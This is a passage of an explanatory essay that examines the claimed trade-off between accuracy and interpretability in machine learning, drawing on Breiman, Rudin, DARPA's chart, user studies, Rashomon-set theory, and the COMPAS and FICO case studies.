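The forest was more accurate than the tree on every dataset, but by very different amounts. It made about one fewer error per hundred cases on the diabetes data and about three fewer on the breast cancer data. On the shuttle data, the tree made about nine times as many errors as the forest, but that was roughly nine mistakes against one among 14,500 test cases. The gap was largest on handwritten digits, but this is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model. The inputs there are the brightness values of 256 pixels, and a tree that splits on individual pixels doesn't give a reader sensible reasons either.

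Breiman also compared a random forest with logistic regression on 155 hepatitis patients, of whom 32 died. Predicting that every patient survives is wrong for 20.6 percent of them. Logistic regression with all 19 inputs was wrong for 17.4 percent and the forest for 12.3 percent, a gap of about five percentage points.

Most of that gap disappears in his own follow-up tests. When he gave the forest only one input, either number 12 or number 17, its error was 14.3 percent. A forest with a single input is really just one curve, which anyone could plot. Logistic regression also did better with input 12 alone, at 15.7 percent, than with all 19. So the readable curve came within two points of the full forest, or about three patients. (He chose the two inputs after analysing the same patients, so these figures may be slightly flattering.)

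He used the hepatitis example to argue that choosing between accuracy and interpretability was the wrong way to frame the problem, a point that people who cite the dilemma often leave out. "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," he wrote. Since the forest had identified the important inputs better than logistic regression had, he advised statisticians to get the most accurate model first and then try to understand it, which is essentially the argument for post-hoc explanation.

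Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that Breiman compared complex models with the wrong simple ones. By "simple" he seems to have meant linear models and trees trained with CART, an algorithm he helped develop in 1984. A linear model has to change the predicted risk of reoffending by the same amount for every extra year of age, while an additive model can let the risk fall with age and then level off, which is more realistic. CART picks questions one at a time by rules of thumb and then prunes the tree, without searching for the best tree overall. Computers in 1984 could hardly have done more, but Rudin says newer algorithms can find accurate, sparse trees in seconds or minutes.

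On this view, Breiman's B for trees is a grade for CART. That seems right, so his table can't support a claim about interpretable models in general. But a better tree might still not have matched the forest on his ten data sets. Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that simple, accurate models should often exist when outcomes are noisy, but that is separate from what Breiman measured.

### DARPA's chart

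The best-known picture of the trade-off is a chart in DARPA's call for proposals, with accuracy on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. Deep learning is at the top left, decision trees are at the bottom right, and other families, such as random forests, lie in between, so the labels form a falling line. DARPA used the chart to show that it wanted to fund research that would make models both more accurate and easier to explain.

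Rudin reproduced the chart in her 2018 paper and called it fictional. It isn't based on data, and neither axis has units. It appears to compare several algorithms on one data set, but DARPA never said which algorithms or which data set. She asks whether it would be fair to compare the 1984 CART algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model and conclude that interpretable models are less accurate.

She also points out that someone could easily produce a falling line by taking a complex model and removing parts of it. The invented lender could drop job history from its four-cell table and keep only high debt. The smaller table is easier to read, but its AUC is 0.63 instead of 0.68. That comparison shows only that the lender removed useful information. It doesn't show that the most accurate model for these applicants is hard to read, because the four-cell table is easy to read too.

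Her other objection is that the chart treats the data as fixed. In practice, a team looks at a model's results, notices something odd, corrects the data and trains again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, such as manhole fires, from records that included dispatchers' typed notes and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. Because the team could read its models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated, and fixing them improved the predictions significantly. In the end, the most accurate predictors were sparse models.

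Being able to read the model led to better accuracy here, which is the reverse of the trade-off. But this is one project, described by someone who worked on it. A team could also use a readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data. So the New York example is a strong argument for using readable models during development, but a weaker one for using them to make the final predictions.

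### How surveys repeated the claim

Rudin wrote that every recent review and commentary she knew stated or implied that the trade-off generally occurs. Surveys from that time partly support her. In 2018, Adadi and Berrada said that models interpretable by design sacrifice accuracy, and cited Breiman's sentence about simple functions as support. Guidotti and colleagues were more careful, writing in their abstract that researchers address the lack of explanations "sometimes at the cost of sacrificing accuracy for interpretability". The word "sometimes" makes this a much weaker claim, one that Rudin could probably accept.

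Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take several positions on the trade-off in their survey, which appeared at the end of 2019, after her paper. In the introduction, they say that focusing only on performance makes systems more opaque, and that this is true in the sense that there is a trade-off between a model's performance and its transparency. The only support they cite is another survey.

Much later, they begin a subsection on the question by saying that it is full of myths and misconceptions. They write that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate, and that the idea that they are is false when the data is well structured and the available inputs are of high quality. They see the trade-off only when the relationship the model has to learn is complex, the data covers a wide range of possible values, and there is enough data to train a complex model. Otherwise, extra complexity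 makes the problem harder to solve.

This position is sensible and close to Rudin's. It matters for high-stakes decisions because lenders and courts often work with a modest number of well-understood inputs. By the reasoning in the survey, a complex model may add little in those cases.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues then present a chart like DARPA's in the same subsection, crediting Gunning's work as an inspiration. Deep learning is again at the accurate and opaque end, and rule-based learning is at the readable and inaccurate end. They call the chart "tentative", but its caption describes it only as the trade-off between interpretability and performance, and the chart omits the conditions given in the text. A reader who copies the chart and its caption will lose both the conditions and the caveat.

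Two subsections later, they mention a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy again, as though they were continuing the same discussion. But this time they define it as a trade-off between how simple and how complete a description of the system's workings is, which is a different problem. Suppose the lender has already chosen its neural network. "Refused because of high debt" is simpler but less complete than an explanation that also covers job history. The network's predictions are equally accurate whichever explanation the lender sends, so this trade-off gives no reason to expect interpretable models to be less accurate.

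The chart also conflicts with their own definition of explainable AI, under which explainability depends on the audience. Logistic regression should have one position for a statistician and another for a loan applicant, but the chart gives it only one. A single label also can't represent both a decision tree with four leaves and one with 200.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say on the same page as their chart that the field still needs a metric for how well a model fits the definition of explainable, and that claims about explainability lack a solid basis without one. This applies to the chart's horizontal axis, which is itself a claim about explainability.

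### The chart as an established fact

Some later authors took the chart at face value. In *Survey on Explainable AI*, Abusitta, Li and Fung (2024) first describe the trade-off as a common belief among researchers and professionals. A few sentences later, they print a chart that they say "illustrates the trade-off", and cite Barredo Arrieta and colleagues among its sources. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues had called their own chart tentative, and it was inspired by DARPA's, which was not based on measurements. Following these citations back does not lead to an experiment that produced the curve.

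Abusitta and colleagues give the examples of images and malware, for which they say linear models are far too inaccurate. That is reasonable for those kinds of data, but their chart isn't limited to them, and it appears in a survey that also discusses health care.

In *Transparent AI*, a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) also include a chart that conflicts with their text. The chart's title presents a trade-off between interpretability and learning performance, but they give no data for it. A few pages later, in their advice to regulators, they write that research shows interpretability and accuracy are not necessarily in conflict when one considers the whole data science process.

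DARPA's chart was a sketch for a funding call and was not meant to report an experiment. In Gunning's slides for prospective bidders, the explainability axis is labeled "notional". DARPA wrote that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain, which allows for exceptions. A defender of the chart could say that it summarizes what many practitioners had seen by 2016. Deep networks had recently overtaken older methods on images and speech, and forests had been beating single CART trees since Breiman's day.

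This defence works for the original chart, but it also limits what anyone can infer from it, because a summary of experience depends on whose experience it is. Rudin had worked on health care, criminal justice, energy and lending, and had not yet come across a high-stakes decision that needed a complete black box, so a sketch of her experience would have had a nearly flat line. The pneumonia results would not fit DARPA's line either, because the two additive models had a higher AUC than both tree ensembles.

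### Do people rank the models in the same order?

Most of the argument has been about accuracy, but the ranking of models by explainability is also an assumption, and both sides tend to share it. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested it in *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of two public-policy problems. They measured accuracy in the usual way. To measure explainability, they asked participants to anticipate a model's output, identify its most important input, and rate how well they thought they understood the model.

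The researchers found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Black boxes could be as explainable to participants as supposedly interpretable models, and the type of model did not determine how well people did on the tasks. The researchers suggest this is because models that experts consider readable have their own weaknesses as explanations, and because more information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse.

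In *Stop Ordering Machine Learning Algorithms by Their Explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) compared five common classes of algorithm on two data sets and asked end users how explainable they found each one. In the chart, explainability falls gradually as accuracy rises. The relationship users perceived was much less gradual, and it varied with the situation, for instance with how complex the data were. In a second experiment, the researchers added post-hoc explanations to complex models. These could make the models seem more explainable, but how much depended on the type of explanation.

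Neither study supports the smooth line in the chart. Herm and colleagues' results still fit a coarser version, in which users find some models clear and others unclear, with little ranking within each group. Bell and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the chart, and they also raise doubts about recommending interpretable models on the grounds that users will understand them better.

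But Rudin and others who favour interpretable models can reasonably reply that anticipating a few outputs doesn't show that a participant could find a hidden error. Spotting something like the asthma rule takes expertise and time, which a short task may not capture. Perceived explainability is even weaker evidence, because people can feel that they understand a misleading explanation.

### Inputs that people understand

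How well people understand a model also depends on its inputs. A four-line rule list is easy to follow only if the reader knows what each line refers to. Two studies from 2026 measured this with the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how well they understand what an input is, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome.

Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, used two public data sets, one for predicting which customers will leave a phone company and the other for predicting who smokes from body measurements and blood tests. After removing incomplete and very fast responses, they had ratings from 54 people. One surprising result was that people found a hearing measurement the hardest input to understand in the smoking data, probably because they didn't know its scale.

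The researchers then chose two sets of inputs, the first containing the five most informative. For the second, they took the ten most informative and kept the five that people understood best. They trained a decision tree and a random forest on each set and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model gets right. Random guessing would score 50 percent on this measure.

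| Data and model | Most informative inputs | More understandable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Phone customers, decision tree | 74.56% | 73.08% |
| Phone customers, random forest | 75.05% | 75.26% |
| Smokers, decision tree | 76.05% | 75.57% |
| Smokers, random forest | 75.70% | 75.49% |

Using understandable inputs lowered the score by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points in three cases and raised it slightly in the fourth. These figures are also a small check of DARPA's chart, which puts forests above trees in accuracy. With the most informative inputs, the forest was half a point ahead on the phone data, and the tree was about a third of a point ahead on the smoking data. With the more understandable inputs, the forest's lead on the phone data grew to about two points. These results come from a single random split of each data set into training and test cases, so the smaller differences may be due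 to chance.

In a larger follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) also studied whether people noticed the difference. They collected about 30 new ratings per input and trained only random forests. On the smoking data, the more understandable set used age and weight in place of a liver enzyme and a blood test for creatinine. Balanced accuracy barely changed, going from 75.35 to 75.25 percent for phone customers and from 75.40 to 75.54 percent for smokers.

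The researchers used SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs, to turn each prediction into a short text listing the inputs for and against it. One group of 59 people rated these texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. The texts with more understandable inputs scored 1.03 points higher on the phone data and 0.08 points higher on the smoking data, but neither difference was statistically significant. Another 60 people saw two texts about the same case side by side and picked the one they understood better. They chose the text with more understandable inputs 185 times out of 300 for phone customers and 200 times out of 300 for smokers, clearly more often than chance.

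A direct comparison is more sensitive than separate ratings, so the two results don't contradict each other. But both rely on what people say they understand, and nobody tested whether they could use the explanations. The follow-up doesn't test the chart's ranking, because every model in it was a random forest, but it shows that reported understanding can vary within one family of models. This is another reason a single label per family is too crude.

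Rossberg and colleagues' conclusion that understandability reduces performance only minimally holds for the choice between two sets of five inputs. They also trained forests on all the inputs, to see how much the results depend on the random division of the data. With all 24 inputs, the forests averaged 83.1 percent balanced accuracy on the smoking data, about 7.5 points more than with either set of five, even though the researchers had tuned only the five-input models. So shortening explanations by using fewer inputs lowered accuracy on the smoking data, but there was apparently no such loss on the phone data when the forests used five inputs instead of 19. The five-input forests on the smoking data were still not interpretable, because they combine far too many trees for anyone to follow.

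## Must an interpretable model be less accurate in principle?

One argument for the trade-off claim doesn't depend on data. Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best model overall must be at least as accurate as the best interpretable one. This is correct, but it doesn't show that interpretable models must be less accurate. The two best models may be equally accurate, and a developer with limited data may not find either of them.

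### The subset argument

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid the dispute over what "interpretable" means. They only suppose that someone has judged each model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ to be interpretable or not. The interpretable ones form a smaller class $\mathcal{F}_I$. Let $L(f)$ be the true error of a model *f*, which is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. Then:

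$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f) \le \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_I} L(f)$$

The best interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model of any kind. If default depends only on debt and job history, as in the invented lender's four-cell table, no network, however complex, can be more accurate than the table.

The inequality also compares ideal models, whereas a lender has to learn from past records. Let $\hat{f}$ be the model in the class with the lowest error on those records. Its true error has two parts:

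$$L(\hat{f}) = \underbrace{\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)}_{\text{lowest error in the class}} + \underbrace{L(\hat{f}) - \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} L(f)}_{\text{excess from limited data}}$$

Statisticians call these the approximation error and the estimation error. Restricting the search to interpretable models can raise the approximation error but never lower it. The restriction often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class of models has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the records. The total error can therefore go up or down.

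Whether the restriction lowers accuracy depends largely on how many records there are compared with how flexible the class is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. If the records far outnumber the VC dimension of the larger class, the estimation error is small with or without the restriction, so any rise in the approximation error lowers accuracy. With fewer records, the restriction may reduce the estimation error enough to offset that rise or even improve accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

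They also describe an exception. If the larger class contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable class doesn't, finding a good model in the larger class may take surprisingly few records, so restricting the choice to interpretable models can reduce accuracy even when data are scarce.

### Two drugs that cancel out

In an invented example, patients recover if they take exactly one of two drugs, A and B, but not if they take both or neither. The four combinations are equally common, and chance reverses the outcome for 10 percent of patients.

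Suppose a points score predicts recovery when a patient's total is above a cut-off. Patients who take neither drug score zero, so the cut-off must be at least zero to classify them correctly. To classify patients who take only one drug correctly, each drug must score above the cut-off. Both drugs together then score even higher, so the model wrongly predicts recovery for patients who take both. A points score can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, which gives an accuracy of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 percent. A two-level decision tree that splits on A and then on B gets all four right and reaches 90 percent.

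People can easily read both models, so the 20-point gap in accuracy comes from using a points score, not from readability. An additive model with one extra term for the pair would also reach 90 percent.

If chance reverses 40 percent of outcomes instead, the points score gets 55 percent and the tree 60 percent. If chance reverses a share ρ of outcomes, the gap between them is 1/4 − ρ/2, so more noise means a smaller gap. This is partly an effect of scale. Guessing gets 50 percent. With little noise, the score gains 20 points over guessing and the tree gains 40. With a lot of noise, they gain 5 and 10, so in both cases the score achieves half of the possible gain over guessing.

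These figures assume enough data to find the best model of each kind. Suppose instead that the developer has records of only four patients, one for each combination, and 40 percent noise. The tree copies whatever happened to those four, so on average it is right for 52 percent of new patients (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The points score copies them too, except when the four outcomes form a pattern it can't represent.

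| Model | Lowest error in its class | Average excess | Average total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points score | 45.0% | 3.5% | 48.5% |
| Two-level tree | 40.0% | 8.0% | 48.0% |

The restriction raises one part of the error by 5 points and lowers the other by about 4.5, so the tree's advantage almost disappears.

A restricted model can also be more accurate than an unrestricted one. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no features, only one of which affects the outcome, and 10 percent of outcomes are flipped at random. The developer has exactly one record for each of the 1,024 combinations of features. A table with a separate cell for each combination reproduces the flipped outcomes and is right for 82 percent of new cases on average. A model limited to one feature will almost certainly use the right one and be right for 90 percent.

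But the gain comes from restricting the model, and developers restrict black boxes too, for instance by limiting the depth of the trees in a random forest or penalizing large weights in a neural network. The fair comparison is therefore with a well-restricted black box, and limited data alone is no reason to expect the readable model to be more accurate than that.

### When the search fails

An algorithm may fail to find the best readable model. In the drug example, half of the patients recover whether or not they take A, and the same is true of B. Neither question improves the prediction on its own, so an algorithm such as CART, which picks one question at a time, may stop before it reaches the 90 percent tree.

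Rudin and her co-authors give another example in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, their 2021 survey. On Monk 2, a classic test problem, CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that got 69.4 percent of test cases right. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best balance of accuracy and size, found a tree with nine leaves that got 73.2 percent right.

Better search can take a lot of computing time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three lists of conditions. A lender using such a rule might refuse anyone who meets every condition on at least one list. If computer scientists are right about which problems are hard, no algorithm can reliably find such a rule in a reasonable time as the number of inputs grows, even when one fits the records perfectly.

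The problem becomes manageable if the algorithm may write the rule differently, as a long series of three-way "or" conditions that must all hold. The new form can express exactly the same decisions, but with forty yes-or-no inputs there are up to 80³, or 512,000, possible conditions, and the result may be far too long to read. In this case, finding a readable model takes more computing time, and a developer who doesn't have that time may have to accept lower accuracy. This is a worst-case result, though. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the best algorithms in 2021 could optimize sparse trees in about ten minutes for thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no inputs.

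### Many good models

It would help to know whether an accurate simple model exists before spending time searching for one. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proposes inferring this from the number of good models. Breiman had noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. The name comes from the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

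Let $\hat{L}(f)$ be a model's error on the training records and θ a small margin. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose training error is within θ of the lowest. For a class with a finite number of models, the Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set:

$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \} \qquad \hat{R}_{ratio}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \frac{|\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta)|}{|\mathcal{F}|}$$

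There are 16 ways to answer yes or no for the four drug combinations. Suppose there are plenty of records and θ is 0.05. With 10 percent noise, only the correct model is in the Rashomon set, so the ratio is 1/16. With 40 percent noise, the set also includes the four models that get one combination wrong, and the ratio rises to 5/16. In this example, the larger Rashomon set includes simpler models, because all four can be written as points scores, but they are still 5 points less accurate than the best model. Membership of the set guarantees only that a model's loss on the training records is within θ of the best model's.

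To show why this might happen in general, Semenova and colleagues first imagine drawing the simple models at random from the complex class. If 1 percent of 100,000 complex models are good, a simple class of 526 models is large enough that, with 99 percent probability, its lowest training error will be close to the lowest true error in the whole complex class. They admit that nobody chooses simple models this way.

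Random drawing also can't explain their experimental results. The ratios they call large are only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. By the same arithmetic, a randomly drawn simple class would need more than 10³⁹ models to have a 99 percent chance of including a good one.

Their other argument assumes, without requiring random drawing, that every good complex model has a simple model nearby (one with similar outputs), and that small changes to a model change its error only slightly. If the Rashomon set is large enough to hold many separate neighbourhoods, it includes at least as many simple models, because each neighbourhood contains one.

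The argument depends mostly on the assumption that every good complex model has a simple neighbour with a similar error. If that holds, the best complex model has one too, and an accurate simple model exists even if the Rashomon set is small. A large set mainly adds more simple models to choose from. The assumption fails in the drug example, because even the closest points score gives a different answer for a quarter of patients.

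Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that the assumption is reasonable. They point out that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read, so the equivalence doesn't show that a small tree would closely approximate it. They also say that small trees approximate deeper ones well if developers keep the deeper ones from overfitting. This is plausible for many data sets but has to be checked for each one.

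Semenova and colleagues tested their theory on 38 public data sets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven levels deep, with a margin of 5 percentage points. They then compared the ratio with the results of five common algorithms, two of which, logistic regression and CART, they counted as simple. Whenever the ratio was large, all five algorithms performed within about 5 points of each other, and their results carried over to new cases.

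When the ratio was small, all five algorithms were still accurate on some data sets, but on others they differed widely or failed on new cases. A small ratio therefore doesn't show that simple models will do badly. The researchers suggest that some ratios were small only because of how they measured them. For example, strongly correlated inputs make the ratio look smaller.

A margin of 5 points is wide for high-stakes decisions, because a hospital might reasonably refuse a simple model that misses five more patients in every hundred. Models that count as simple in these experiments also aren't always readable, since some of the data sets have hundreds of inputs.

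Because the ratio is hard to calculate, the researchers suggest that developers run several standard algorithms instead. If these perform about equally well, it is probably worth looking for an interpretable model. This is sensible advice, but if logistic regression is one of them, the developer has already found a fairly simple model without using any theory about Rashomon sets.

### Does noise favour simple models?

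Many high-stakes predictions are noisy. Whether someone is arrested again after leaving prison depends partly on things no database contains yet, such as whether they will find a job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise of this kind leads developers to simple models in four steps:

1. Random errors in the labels make a model's measured error vary more from one sample of records to another.
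2. Because of this variation, good results on the training records are a less reliable guide to new cases.
3. The developer notices the problem when testing on held-back records and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. The simpler class has a higher Rashomon ratio, so even simpler models in it may also perform well.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise, including noise that affects some groups more than others. For the second, they prove an upper limit on the gap between training error and true error, and this limit rises with the variation. They simulated the third step, a prediction about how developers behave, on four data sets. As they added noise, the best depth for a CART tree fell.

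Semenova and colleagues prove the fourth step for trees with yes-or-no inputs, under two assumptions. The first is that enough of the inputs are useless, meaning that a tree built only from them isn't good. The second is that every leaf of every good tree gets more training records right than wrong, by at least a share θ of all the records. They say that both assumptions usually hold in practice, but the second gets harder to meet as noise increases. Suppose the best tree is wrong for 30 percent of records. Its correct predictions then outnumber its mistakes by 40 percent of the records, so at most eight of its leaves can meet the condition if θ is 5 percent, and at most forty if θ is 1 percent.

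Their experiments don't rely on this assumption. Across 19 data sets, the ratio fell as they allowed deeper trees or linear models with more inputs. They also reversed up to 25 percent of the labels on 12 data sets and found that, on average, the number of good trees of a fixed depth rose with the share of labels reversed.

A higher ratio in the simpler class doesn't mean that its best model is as accurate as the best complex one, because each ratio compares models only with the best in their own class. The evidence for the simpler class comes from the third step, where it does better on held-back records. A simpler model can still be unreadable, though. The researchers found that boosting also needs fewer trees when there is more noise, but a model with 50 trees instead of 200 is still a black box.

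The researchers say that the link between noise and larger Rashomon sets is mostly based on experiments. Yet they call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in areas such as criminal justice and lending. Their theory gives a good reason to look for a simple model in those areas, but whether one is accurate enough still depends on the data.

The theory helps least when the data are clean. If the best model makes almost no mistakes, there are few other ways to do nearly as well, so the good models mostly make the same predictions. A simple model may still be among them, since the correct rule may itself be simple, as it is for the two drugs. But there aren't enough good models for the developer to count on one of them being simple.

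### Sparse and interpretable models

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her co-authors concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, but they deny that there is any evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The drug example with 10 percent noise shows how both can be true. A model restricted to checking one drug is right for 50 percent of patients, while the tree that checks both is right for 90 percent and is still easy to read.

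They also argue that a model can be too sparse to be interpretable, because people distrust very simple accounts of complicated matters. For loans, they suggest building several small models, such as one for the length of an applicant's credit history and one for past defaults, and combining their results in a larger model. The combined model would have more terms than a short points score, but a loan officer might find it easier to follow.

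This distinction might seem to save their claim by redefining interpretability. They define it by constraints that can differ widely between fields, and they expect teams to refine the measure during a project. A team could therefore allow a tree with five leaves, then 50, then 500, until it matches the black box's accuracy, and call the result interpretable. If this were allowed, no experiment could show that requiring interpretability reduces accuracy.

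Researchers can prevent this by deciding what counts as readable before they measure accuracy, preferably by testing whether the intended readers can use such models. Dziugaite and colleagues need a similar condition for their mathematics. Their conclusions follow only if the judgement about which models are interpretable does not depend on the training records.

For tabular data, Rudin and her co-authors mostly pass this test. They prefer models they call fully interpretable, such as sparse trees, whose whole calculation a person can understand. This standard is demanding, and experiments can test whether models that meet it lose accuracy. For images, they accept neural networks that people can understand only in part. Their general claim therefore relies on a looser standard for images than for tabular data, and to that extent it benefits from a flexible definition.

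Their own training formula also penalizes models for being hard to interpret. This is consistent with their position, because a model that fits the training records slightly less well can do just as well on new cases. But a strong enough penalty will eventually reduce accuracy, so the useful question is whether this happens before or after the model becomes readable.

### Does reading a model help its builders improve it?

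Rudin and her co-authors also make a bolder claim, that "interpretability often begets accuracy". They are talking about projects in which the data can be revised, such as Rudin's on New York's electricity grid, where reading the models led the team to correct the data.

The subset argument is consistent with this, because it compares models on the same data. The inequality holds both before and after a team cleans its data, but it doesn't apply between a readable model trained on the cleaned data and a black box trained on the original data. Those may be the real alternatives if nobody would have found the mistakes without reading a model.

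The comparison also depends on the measure used. A repair that makes a model safer, such as correcting the pneumonia model's asthma term, can lower its test score. An interpretable model can therefore look worse in a standard comparison after someone reads it and fixes a dangerous error.

Rudin and colleagues describe how large Rashomon sets could make such repairs easier. In their experience, users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model they get, because they can see its flaws. Normally a developer would have to add a constraint and retrain the model after each complaint. Newer algorithms can list all the good models of some simple kinds, and users can browse the list for one that fits what they know. For data on people scored by COMPAS, one tool displays the 1,365 best sparse trees. A judge who thinks predicted risk should never fall as the number of past offences rises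 could discard every tree that breaks this rule. Any trees left would still be accurate.

Reading a model may often help. To measure how much, researchers could give many teams the same raw data and time, and randomly assign each team to build either a readable model or a black box with post-hoc explanations. They could then compare the results on new cases.

Rudin adds that typing errors may make a black box do worse in practice than in tests. If staff mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms, which have 130 or more factors, will contain at least one error, compared with about 5 percent of forms with five factors. Some of these errors will change decisions, and a test on clean records would miss them. But this advantage comes from having few inputs, so a black box with five inputs would share it.

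## How much accuracy do interpretable models lose on tabular data?

On yes-or-no predictions from tabular data, the best additive models usually come within about two percentage points of boosted trees, and on some data sets they do better. The gap seems larger when the task is to predict a quantity, such as a price. It is also larger when additive models are compared with pretrained neural networks for tables, a newer kind of model that now outperforms boosted trees too.

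### Predicting rearrest

The best-known comparisons use records that the news organization ProPublica collected on people a Florida county had scored with COMPAS. The records show who was arrested again within two years. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS draws on 137 questions and returns a score from 1 to 10, where 5 or more means medium or high risk.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares COMPAS with CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list. CORELS produced Rudin's example of a rule list, which has three rules about age, sex and prior offences. Across ten splits of the data, the CORELS lists predicted correctly for an average of 66.5 percent of people. COMPAS predicted correctly for 66.0 percent, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of arrest.

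In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid trained a logistic regression on only a person's age and number of previous convictions. Its predictions were correct about 67 percent of the time. Dressel and Farid also asked 400 people online to judge 50 short descriptions of defendants each. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, these participants averaged 62 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS.

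On these data, COMPAS, a secret tool with 137 questions, was no more accurate than predictions from two facts that any court already knows. This is a strong argument against using COMPAS but a weaker one about interpretable models in general, because human experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm. Dressel and Farid provided part of the missing comparison with machine learning by training a more flexible model, a nonlinear support vector machine, on seven facts. It was about 65 percent accurate.

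All of these predictors are weak. About 45 percent of the people in the data were arrested again, so predicting no new arrests would be right 55 percent of the time. When the available data are this weakly related to the outcome, any sensible method ends up in the same narrow range of accuracy, so the comparison can't show how the methods would differ on more predictive data. The simple models also had an advantage because they learned from records from the same county as the test data. The rule lists, like COMPAS, wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black defendants than for white ones, so being readable did not make them fairer by race.

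### The FICO challenge

Credit data gave a similar result with better predictors. In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity credit and invited teams to build a black box that predicted repayment and then explain it. Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University found that it didn't need the black box. Rudin and Joanna Radin report in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that deep neural networks and classical linear methods differed by less than 1 percent in accuracy, which was within the margin of error from random sampling. The team entered an additive model built from several small models, the design that Rudin and her co-authors later recommended for loans, and FICO gave the entry a special award.

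This account comes from a competitor, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. The inputs are a better reason for caution. Before anyone trained a model, credit experts had condensed each applicant's history into 23 summary figures, one of which is itself a combined risk estimate. The simple models therefore owe part of their accuracy to calculations that the applicant can't see.

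### How boosting can produce readable curves

The additive model that does best in most comparisons is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a later version of the method behind the pneumonia model. Its score for a case *x* is the sum of its terms:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here β₀ is a constant, each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one input, and each *f*ⱼₖ is a small grid for one pair of inputs. For a yes-or-no outcome, a fixed formula turns the score into a probability.

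In ordinary boosting, each new tree can use several inputs, so their effects can't be separated afterwards. An EBM is trained the same way, except that each tree can use only one input. The algorithm fits a tiny tree on the first input to the current errors, adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve, then moves on to the next input, cycling through all the inputs thousands of times.

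The invented lender's 1,000 applicants illustrate this procedure, if we simplify by working directly with probabilities and squared errors. The model starts by giving everybody the average risk of 0.17, but 32 percent of people with high debt default, and 12 percent of the others. The average errors are therefore +0.15 and −0.05. With a step size of one tenth, the first tree raises the debt curve by 0.015 for the first group and lowers it by 0.005 for the second. The next tree adjusts the curve for job history, and the one after that adjusts debt again. After many rounds, the predicted risks settle at about 0.09 for applicants with neither problem, 0.25 for those with one and 0.42 for those with both, compared with true rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50.

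The algorithm then holds the curves fixed and looks for pairs of inputs that explain the remaining errors. Here, people with both problems default 8 percentage points more often than the curves predict, so the algorithm adds a term for that pair, which makes the model match the table. Without this term, the model still ranks the applicants in the same order as the table, so its AUC is also 0.68. A lender that set a limit of 0.30 would refuse the same people using either the model or the table.

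Additive models can compete with black boxes because their curves can bend wherever the data require it, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression, and their pair terms capture the largest combined effects. They can't represent patterns that depend on three or more inputs together, but a black box gains little from this ability if such patterns are weak or too faint to learn from the available records. As Greenwell points out in *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, the explanation is also exact, because the plotted terms are the whole model.

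### How to find the best small tree

Sparse trees and rule lists compete differently, by using better search algorithms. CORELS and GOSDT (the tree algorithm that beat CART on the Monk 2 problem) both use the kind of training formula Rudin writes out, with a penalty λ for each rule or leaf. There are far too many possible rule lists and trees to try them all, but the algorithms can prove they have found the best one because they can rule out most candidates without building them.

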